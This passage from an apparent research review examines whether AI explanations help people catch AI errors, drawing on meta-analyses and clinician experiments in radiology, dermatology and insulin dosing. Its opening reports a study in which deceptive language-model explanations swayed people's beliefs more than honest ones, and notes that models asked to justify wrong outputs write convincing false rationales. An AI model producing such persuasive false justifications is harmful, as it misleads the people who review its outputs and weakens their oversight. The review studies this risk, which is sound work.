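A rationale for a wrong recommendation has to argue for something false, and there is direct evidence that language models do this well. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered online experiment on news headlines. Participants read either honest AI explanations of whether a headline was true or deceptive ones that argued for the wrong verdict. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than the honest ones, and misled people more than a wrong verdict without any explanation did.

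The researchers produced those explanations deliberately, which few vendors would do. But Palod and colleagues told V3 to explain why an answer is correct, and that instruction produces the same kind of text whenever the answer is wrong. A hospital that asks a language model to justify every output of its bleeding detector would get misleading arguments for the wrong outputs, written in the same style as the honest arguments for the correct ones.

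An alternative is to show users the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments in which Cohen, Kraus and colleagues compared four kinds of support. Participants recovered from the AI's errors 37.5% of the time when they had seen only this estimate, and 16.2% of the time when they had seen a fluent explanation. The first version of their paper described a "persuasion paradox". A revision in August 2026 dropped the phrase and reported that the differences in error recovery across the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). It concludes that no single strategy works for every task.

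A probability indicates how uncertain a system is, but a written explanation can also identify the source of the uncertainty, so that a reviewer knows what to check. Suppose a fact-checking system labels the claim "the city cut its police budget last year" as false, with 60% confidence. An explanation of the verdict would give evidence against the claim, perhaps a council report in which spending rose. An explanation of the uncertainty would add that a newspaper article describes a cut and that the two sources may be using different financial years, which a reader could check by opening both documents.

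Sun's thesis includes a method for writing explanations of this second kind. It finds the agreements and conflicts between the claim and the evidence that most affect the model's uncertainty, then directs the model to describe them. People who compared the results with explanations from ordinary prompting rated them as more helpful and more consistent with the evidence. Such ratings need careful interpretation, because Palod's participants found V3's justifications the most helpful of all. Sun's thesis also contains a user study of how evidence and written explanations each help people validate a fact-checking system's verdicts. In the loan example, an officer who reads a paragraph about the applicant's debts has to trust the model's account of the file. If the model instead points to two entries that contradict each other, the officer can check them even if the model's account of its own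 reasoning is wrong.

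## What the pooled experiments show about reviewers' decisions

The results at MIT Solve and on the exam problems depended partly on the tasks, people and AI models that the researchers chose. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect and how much it varies between settings. The meta-analyses that isolate the effect of explanations find that, on average, explanations add little to the accuracy of people who can already see the AI's output.

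### Two comparisons

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task unaided, with an AI's output, or with the output and an explanation. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) used this design to test how well 4,302 online workers classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and concluded that explanations improved performance.

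An experiment that compares people who saw explained AI outputs with people who worked unaided measures the combined effect of the output and the explanation. Only a comparison with people who saw the output without an explanation isolates the explanation's effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. A vendor could truthfully report that people using its explainable AI were almost 12 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, even though the whole gain came before anyone saw an explanation.

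Experiments use different measures of performance, so meta-analyses convert the results to a common scale. The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Suppose loan officers get 70% of decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A standardised mean difference of 0.5 then means a gain of 5 points, and 0.1 means a gain of 1 point. The pooled figures below all use this scale, with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

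### A small average gain

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all measuring the share of decisions people got right. Explained AI raised performance by 0.52 compared with no aid (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but by only 0.09 compared with AI output alone (0.01 to 0.16). For the loan officers, these effects would be about 5 points and 0.9 points. Most of the benefit of explained AI therefore seems to come from the AI's output.

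Even the 0.09 may be too high, because flaws in the design, conduct or reporting of some studies may have distorted their results. Some studies did not report how they assigned people to groups, for example, and others excluded participants after assigning them. Haag rated 17 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns (a moderate rating) and four as having a high risk.

| Studies comparing explained output with output alone | Average effect | 95% interval |
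|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Moderate risk | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Higher-risk studies reported larger gains, and chance does not readily explain the difference between the three risk groups (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The interval still extends to a gain of 0.15, or 1.5 points for the loan officers, so explanations may have a small benefit. Haag also reports the moderate-risk effect as significant (p = 0.02), but its interval includes zero, which is inconsistent with that p-value.

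These ratings are somewhat lenient. Haag counted a study as low risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not published an analysis plan in advance, because such plans are uncommon in many of the fields involved. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the researchers tried several analyses and reported the most favourable.

No type of explanation did significantly better than another. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with wide intervals for the last two. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation suits the task. A counterfactual may help someone explore how to change an outcome but slow down someone who only has to classify a case.

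Haag could not test whether more faithful explanations help more, because most studies did not report how valid their explanations were. The analysis also could not compare post-hoc explanations with inherently interpretable models, because nearly all the studies used post-hoc explanations. The pooled result therefore mainly describes post-hoc explanations, and an interpretable model, such as a points rule that a loan officer can check by hand, might do better.

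An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, included nine articles and found an effect of 0.07 compared with AI output alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag included three times as many articles, which gave a narrower interval but almost the same average.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

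An explanation should also help people and AI do better together than either does alone, by showing reviewers when to overrule the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers to test whether such gains occur. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

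When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when the AI is wrong.

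Vaccaro and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in results between experiments that gave explanations and those that did not. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because the two sets of experiments may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Harder tasks in the experiments with explanations, for instance, could have hidden a benefit. It may also matter whether participants found out if their decisions had been right, as *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues from a re-analysis of the same papers.

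Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find, read and analyse newer experiments with generative AI. By October 2026, the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35.

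Experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them (p = 0.002). This is consistent with Haag's finding because the comparison measures the combined effect of the AI and its explanation. The experiments with explanations may have used better models, for example. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, did not correct for the number of factors they tested, and do not treat it as evidence that explanations caused the larger gains.

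### Effects that cancel out

Although the average effect is near zero, explanations may help in some settings and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated how much the effect varies and calculated that in a new setting it could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. For the loan officers, that would mean anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 7. In medicine, the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted five studies in which explanations improved performance, six in which they had no effect and two in which they made it worse.

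The true range may be narrower, since Schemmer and colleagues estimated it from only 11 comparisons. In Haag's larger set of 68 results, removing five outliers eliminated most of the variation between studies and left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10. A few settings may therefore differ greatly from the rest, and someone introducing a new tool cannot rule out that theirs is one of them.

Opposite effects can also occur within a single experiment. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. For each of twelve cars, participants made a first judgement, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. About half also saw a chart of SHAP shares. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time, and participants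 never learned how well they were doing.

Over the twelve tasks, the average participant abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation about once and switched from a wrong judgement to a right one only 0.6 times, so the AI's advice made decisions worse on balance.

After the tasks, participants rated how transparent they found the AI, how competent they thought it was and how far they considered it responsible for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate how these perceptions were related to harmful switches. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was related to harmful switches in three ways:

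| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent were misled less often, which is the benefit designers hope for. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. Together, these two indirect effects outweighed the direct benefit. An experiment that reported only the total effect would have missed that benefit, and if the opposing effects had been slightly closer in size, it would have found no effect.

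This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it, because the researchers randomised who saw explanations, not who found the AI transparent or trusted it. Participants gave their ratings after the tasks, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had already followed it. The experiment also does not establish that explanations increased harmful reliance overall. The direct effect was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches across the two randomised groups was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

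Perceived transparency had a total association of 0.174 with beneficial switches, almost the same as with harmful ones, although Matschak and colleagues emphasise that they found no comparable paths to beneficial switches. Participants who found the AI transparent switched more in both directions, which does little to improve accuracy when the AI is right only half the time.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for written explanations. The explanations led people to rely more on the AI's predictions, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Average accuracy did not change. People took longer over each decision when the explanation was persuasive, which could matter to a radiologist with a queue of urgent scans.

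### How much an explanation could have added

Disappointing results may also reflect badly designed experiments. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can blame poor decisions on participants' biases only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to have found biased behaviour, and only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

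If researchers ask people to judge loan applications without telling them how many applicants repay, how often the model is right or how mistakes will be scored, participants cannot work out the best decision. An explanation that shows which inputs the model used does not give them this information. A participant who approves a doubtful applicant may be relying too much on the model, or may reasonably assume that most people repay.

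Guo and colleagues, whose proof about ideal reasoners appears above, offer a way to calculate how much an explanation could add before anyone tests it. Their benchmark is the average result of someone who makes perfect use of the available information:

R = Σ_v p(v) × max_a [ Σ_s p(s | v) × u(a, s) ]

Here, v is what the person sees, such as an application and the model's output, and p(v) is how often it occurs. The variable s is the truth, such as whether the applicant would repay, and p(s | v) is its probability given v. The value of taking action a when s is true is u(a, s). For each v, the formula takes the expected value of the best action, then averages these values over all cases.

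In an invented example, 70 of every 100 applicants would repay, and a decision scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Information used perfectly | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Only the overall repayment rate | 70% |
| The loan officers' own decisions | 82% |
| Everything in the file | 85% |

Someone who knows only the repayment rate does best by approving everyone. Using the files perfectly would add 15 points, a gain Guo and colleagues call the theoretic value of explanation. This value is the same for every kind of explanation, because none adds information to the files. But the officers' own decisions already reflect most of that information, so an explanation could help them gain at most 3 more points, which is its human-complementary value. Its behavioural value is the difference in performance an experiment measures between officers who see explanations and officers who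 do not.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments. In the first, on deceptive hotel reviews, people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting words raised accuracy, as described above, and showing similar reviews raised it by about 8 percentage points. In the second, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Nearly all the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The original experimenters could have predicted this result by first testing people without explanations.

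The method requires cases with known answers and a large enough sample to estimate the probabilities. With images, almost every case is unique, so a naive calculation can make the benchmark look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and testing the benchmark on cases they did not use to build it. The calculation also has to allow for information the reviewer may have that the model was not given, such as how a patient looks.

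The objection of Hullman and colleagues affects the interpretation of a null result more than the result itself. If an experiment randomly assigns explanations and finds no gain, explanations did not help those people with that task, whether because of bias, missing information or a lack of room to improve. A hospital could use this method to find out whether its radiologists have anything to gain from explanations of the bleeding detector's outputs. But a possible gain is no reason to treat the detector as safer until someone measures an actual one.

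### What accuracy leaves out

The main weakness of the pooled results for a safety assessment is that they measure accuracy. Haag's analysis treats accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one as equal mistakes, whereas the harm formula above weights them separately. Explanations with opposite effects on safety can therefore produce the same average gain in accuracy.

Suppose the loan officers review 10,000 outputs, of which 7,500 are right. Haag's average effect of 0.09 would mean 90 more correct decisions. An explanation could produce this gain by helping officers reject 90 more wrong outputs. It could also do so by leading them to accept an extra 1.8% of all outputs, whether right or wrong. They would then accept 135 more right outputs and 45 more wrong ones, for the same net gain of 90. The two explanations would score equally in a meta-analysis of accuracy, though only the first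 reduces the number of wrong outputs that officers accept.

Part of the gain may come from people accepting more of the AI's advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found improvements from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best combination of people and AI. In those settings, people can become more accurate by accepting more of its advice. Mishra and colleagues found that written rationales raised accuracy mainly by increasing acceptance of correct advice, and they caution against reading their results as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

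Vaccaro and colleagues recommend performance measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error. They note that where rare mistakes are extremely harmful, as in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth keeping a person in the process even if the AI is more accurate on average. A radiologist who catches most of the bleeds a detector misses, but wrongly overrules it on a larger number of harmless scans, may save lives and still be scored as making the detector worse in a meta-analysis of accuracy.

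## Experiments with clinicians

To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong and count how often people accept them. Medical researchers have run the most direct tests of this kind, sometimes making the advice wrong on purpose.

### How far wrong advice misleads

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested grade with each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the grades. They made the first ten correct, so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

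| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, and still misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between wrong suggestions and none, so part of each gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. A figure in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that the interface could also display a heatmap. Readers therefore did not have only the suggestions to go on, but the heatmap clearly did not protect them from the wrong ones.

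In the press release, Dratsch proposes teaching users how a system reasons, among other safeguards. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, describes a trial that gives some reason to doubt the value of such teaching. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, yet those who received language-model advice with serious errors planted in half the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

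Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 both with and without AI.

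An AI system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a finding. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Working alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they worked with the AI. The study was small and had an unusually high number of AI errors, but it bears on explainability because an AI system cannot highlight a finding it has missed.

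### A map of the model's fault

In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether saliency maps would protect clinicians from a model with an obvious fault. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine vignettes describing patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible.

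Two of the nine vignettes came without AI advice, to establish a baseline, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The other six came with a model's predictions, and the model was biased in three of them, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from the US government's patient-safety agency. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see saliency maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

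The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the researchers trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. It therefore gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its saliency maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, but not the lungs, so a clinician who understood the maps had good reason to ignore the prediction.

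Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, gives the changes from that baseline in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the models were biased, the maps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have, and the maps did little to correct this.

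Saliency maps can misrepresent a model, but here the highlighted bones matched what the researchers had trained the model to use. The explanation appeared faithful, and the failure came when clinicians had to understand it and recognise the error. Some may not have looked at the map, and others may have thought the highlighted area was where the AI had found signs of pneumonia. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had considered the maps obvious, had expected participants to notice the fault, and were surprised when the maps seemed to make no difference.

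Accuracy was slightly higher with the maps for both kinds of model. Taken at face value, the figures imply that advice without maps would lower overall accuracy if a biased model produced more than about a fifth of the predictions, while the threshold for advice with maps would be about a third. A hospital could not rely on that difference, because the maps may well have no protective effect. Any protection was also incomplete, since clinicians with maps and a biased model still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

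This is the most direct evidence against the assumption behind the FDA's independent-review criterion, that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The evidence is still indirect, because software that analyses X-rays cannot qualify for the exemption that includes this criterion, and doctors may find a cited guideline easier to check than a coloured patch on an image. The participants were also younger than the average clinician and were answering an online survey. Their job is to decide on treatment, and radiologists might have found the maps more useful.

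### More trust, similar accuracy

A highlighted region also does not show what the model found there. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system to avoid this. It searches a magnified image of a skin lesion for signs that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then names the signs and outlines each one on the image, so a dermatologist can check whether each sign is really there.

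The researchers asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the explanation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on melanomas and on moles, rose when the clinicians saw the diagnosis but barely changed when they also saw the explanation.

| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
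|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Chance could easily explain the last gain in accuracy (p = 0.34). But when clinicians saw explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system's decisions by about 18%. They also agreed with the system slightly more often, by more than chance would explain. Agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points (uncertainty range −1.2 to 10.9), so it is unclear whether explanations made overreliance worse, and there is no sign that they reduced it.

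In the last phase, the system also showed how certain it was, which could have warned clinicians about doubtful diagnoses. Their average trust score was 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was not. The phases always came in the same order, so some of the rise in confidence may reflect familiarity with the images. Clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images tended to gain more from the explanations, though the correlation was weak. Those who rarely performed such examinations became less accurate.

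The 2024 result for this system may not be conclusive. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) concluded in a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, that explanations of this type do make diagnoses more accurate.

Saliency maps helped neurosurgeons about as little as named signs had helped dermatologists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers a study in which 35 neurosurgeons interpreted 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and saliency maps. If every surgeon read every scan in each condition, the maps added seven correct readings out of 875.

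In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, breast radiologists got no benefit from a heatmap alone. They rated it the least useful aid because it mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while they were studying the lesion itself. Adding the algorithm's certainty to the heatmap improved accuracy by 2.8%. Certainty also influenced whether the radiologists changed a diagnosis more than anything else did, whereas in the dermatology study it left trust unchanged. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for heatmaps, since the stated certainty may account for all of it.

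Many medical studies of explanations do not measure whether clinicians catch the AI's errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists said that explanations made them more willing to adopt an AI tool and helped them to confirm or challenge its advice. Their ratings do not measure whether they would have challenged the advice that was wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measured accuracy but used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people more likely to follow the advice would look beneficial.

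*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested clinicians on photographs of people with genetic syndromes, with tentatively more encouraging results. When the AI was wrong, clinicians' average confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them. When it was right, their confidence rose more with explanations. A safety argument needs this pattern, but the uncertainty around these figures is large.

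Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images, and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. They rejected another 90 articles after reading them because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations. They concluded that feature attributions more often improve clinicians' opinions of a system, and that the effects on decisions are unclear. In several studies, explanations that use similar cases or recognisable medical concepts seemed to work better for both opinions and decisions.

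### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a study of written ones. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

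| Output shown | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the rationales produced a statistically significant gain over working alone. They also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 14.2).

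Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote rationales and in 15 when it gave single diagnoses, so the radiologists who saw rationales also had slightly better advice. Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether this difference accounted for the result.

The first check was a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with a rationale as with a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). A radiologist who would be right 70% of the time with a single diagnosis would be right about 79% of the time with a rationale.

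In the second check, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The advantage was no longer significant. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with rationales, 89.6% with single diagnoses and 95.8% with ranked lists, which had done worst before. Judging by the percentages, only about eight cases remained, and they were fairly easy, since radiologists working alone got 77.6% of them right. The researchers point out that this check discards the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The check is too weak to rule out a benefit, but it compares radiologists on identical cases with equally good advice, which the regression can only approximate.

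Length is another possible explanation. The rationales averaged 189 words. The "single diagnosis" outputs averaged 63, because some included a brief reason or repeated the case description. After the researchers adjusted for the length of the outputs and of the radiologists' answers, and for the time the radiologists took, the advantage of rationales over single diagnoses shrank to 2.5 points. Explaining a diagnosis takes more words than stating it, so adjusting for length may remove some of the real effect.

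Spitzer and colleagues suggest that rationales worked by helping radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. The rates at which radiologists followed its advice support this when rationales are compared with ranked lists, but not when they are compared with single diagnoses, because radiologists followed wrong advice equally often with both. These rates are rough, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with rationales and five with single diagnoses.

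Most of the advantage of rationales over single diagnoses came from radiologists accepting correct advice. With rationales, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses at least 90.8% of the time, so they accepted correct advice in about 73% of all cases. With single diagnoses, GPT-4 was right in 75% of cases and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses at most 90.1% of the time, or in about 68% of all cases. This difference accounts for at least 5 of the 7.2 points, and arose partly because radiologists with rationales received more correct advice. Better answers in the cases where GPT-4 was wrong account for at most about 2 points.

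The radiologists did reject about 70% of the wrong diagnoses in these cases, whereas the students who saw reasoning traces for exam problems rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers. But the radiologists rejected as many without a rationale, so their medical knowledge probably explains the difference. The ranked list seems to have made that knowledge less effective. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, yet most radiologists chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. The FDA had earlier reasoned that a list of options invites less automatic acceptance than a single answer, but in this experiment the list had the opposite effect.

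The researchers used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. A better model would leave fewer errors to catch.

### Reasons made faulty on purpose

Jabbour's trial paired bad predictions with explanations that revealed they were bad. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did the reverse, attaching false reasons to a model's ordinary advice. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a post-hoc method related to SHAP lists the factors behind each dose, including pairs that act together.

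Eight doctors chose doses for 40 cases alone, with the model's recommendation, and with the recommendation and its explanation. The researchers compared their choices with doses set by three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with both. The improvement from the explanation was not statistically significant, but the doctors' confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

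For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations without telling the doctors, so that factors appeared with the wrong effects. Experts confirmed that the results made no medical sense. The explanations then helped the doctors less and in some cases made them do worse, especially junior doctors with one to three years' experience.

The junior doctors evidently paid attention to the explanations, so a nonsensical reason could discourage them from choosing a reasonable dose. However, He and colleagues calculated the benefit from both accuracy and confidence. Part of the loss in benefit may therefore be a drop in confidence, which is a sensible response to an explanation that makes no sense. With eight doctors and ten cases, the test can show that the content of an explanation matters, but not how large the danger is.

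The way the researchers improved the genuine explanations raises a different safety problem. Specialists reviewed the explanations, and the engineers added constraints that penalised any that contradicted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after their insulin was halved. The original explanation listed this as a reason to give less insulin, while the revised one listed it as a reason to give more. The share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

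The dosing model stayed the same throughout. If the original explanation was wrong about the model, the constraint corrected the explanation. But if the model actually lowered the dose as blood sugar rose, the constraint hid a dangerous fault behind a plausible explanation. Comparing explanations with medical knowledge cannot distinguish these two cases. Someone would have to change the blood-sugar reading and see what dose the model recommended.

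### From case descriptions to patients

No patient's treatment depended on the answers in these experiments. Participants typed a diagnosis, a grade or a dose, so the experiments test whether clinicians notice an error, but not whether they correct it in time. In a hospital, a colleague or a later test may reveal a mistake before it does damage, but a tired doctor with a full ward may also make mistakes that a volunteer at a computer would avoid. Vignettes can therefore overstate or understate harm, and their results do not show which.

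The number of errors is artificial too. Suppose a wrong suggestion lowers an inexperienced radiologist's accuracy by 60 percentage points, as the gap in the mammogram study suggests. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in that experiment, they would lead the radiologist to make 180 extra grading errors per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 12 if 2% were wrong. But people who rarely see a system fail may stop looking for failures, and each error would then do more damage in practice than in the experiment.

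Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the harm from incorrect decisions. The false diagnoses in Jabbour's trial might lead to unnecessary antibiotics for one patient and delayed heart failure treatment for another. A hospital would need to know how often each happens before it could apply the harm formula above.

A single session cannot capture gradual effects either. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, where doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the fall, and the study did not concern explanations. But if using AI does make clinicians less skilled, they will also become worse at judging whether an explanation makes sense.

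Sánchez warns against treating the shortage of strong evidence of harm as evidence of safety, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits. Trials can measure patient outcomes. The Swedish mammography trial discussed below, for example, counted cancers that appeared between screenings. A comparable test of explanations would randomise whether clinicians see them in routine care and then follow the patients.

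## Whether explanations help people notice discrimination

In Jabbour's trial, clinicians rarely noticed that a model was judging patients by their age, even when saliency maps highlighted signs of age. Discrimination can be even harder to notice when each decision looks defensible on its own, and most explanations cover only one decision. A radiologist can check a suspect output against the patient's scan, but to find discrimination, someone has to compare how a system treats different groups across many decisions.

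Suppose the bank's model refuses applicants who have high debts or have spent less than two years in their current job. The figures below are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused for high debt | 150 | 150 |
| Refused for a short employment record | 150 | 350 |
| Approved | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) |
| Refused for a short record but would have repaid | 60 of 150 (40%) | 245 of 350 (70%) |

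Every refusal letter gives a true reason that a lender could sensibly consider. A loan officer who read all 800 letters without sorting them by gender would find nothing odd. Yet the model approves women at 71% of the rate for men. Many of the women have short records because they changed jobs after parental leave, which is weak evidence of whether they will repay. The bank can't easily discover this, because the applicants it refuses never get the chance to repay.

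An investigator can use the gap in approval rates to decide where to look, which no individual letter makes possible. But the gap doesn't prove discrimination by itself. It would be the same size if women with short records defaulted as often as men with short records, and the bank would then have a better defence.

### Traits the model never sees

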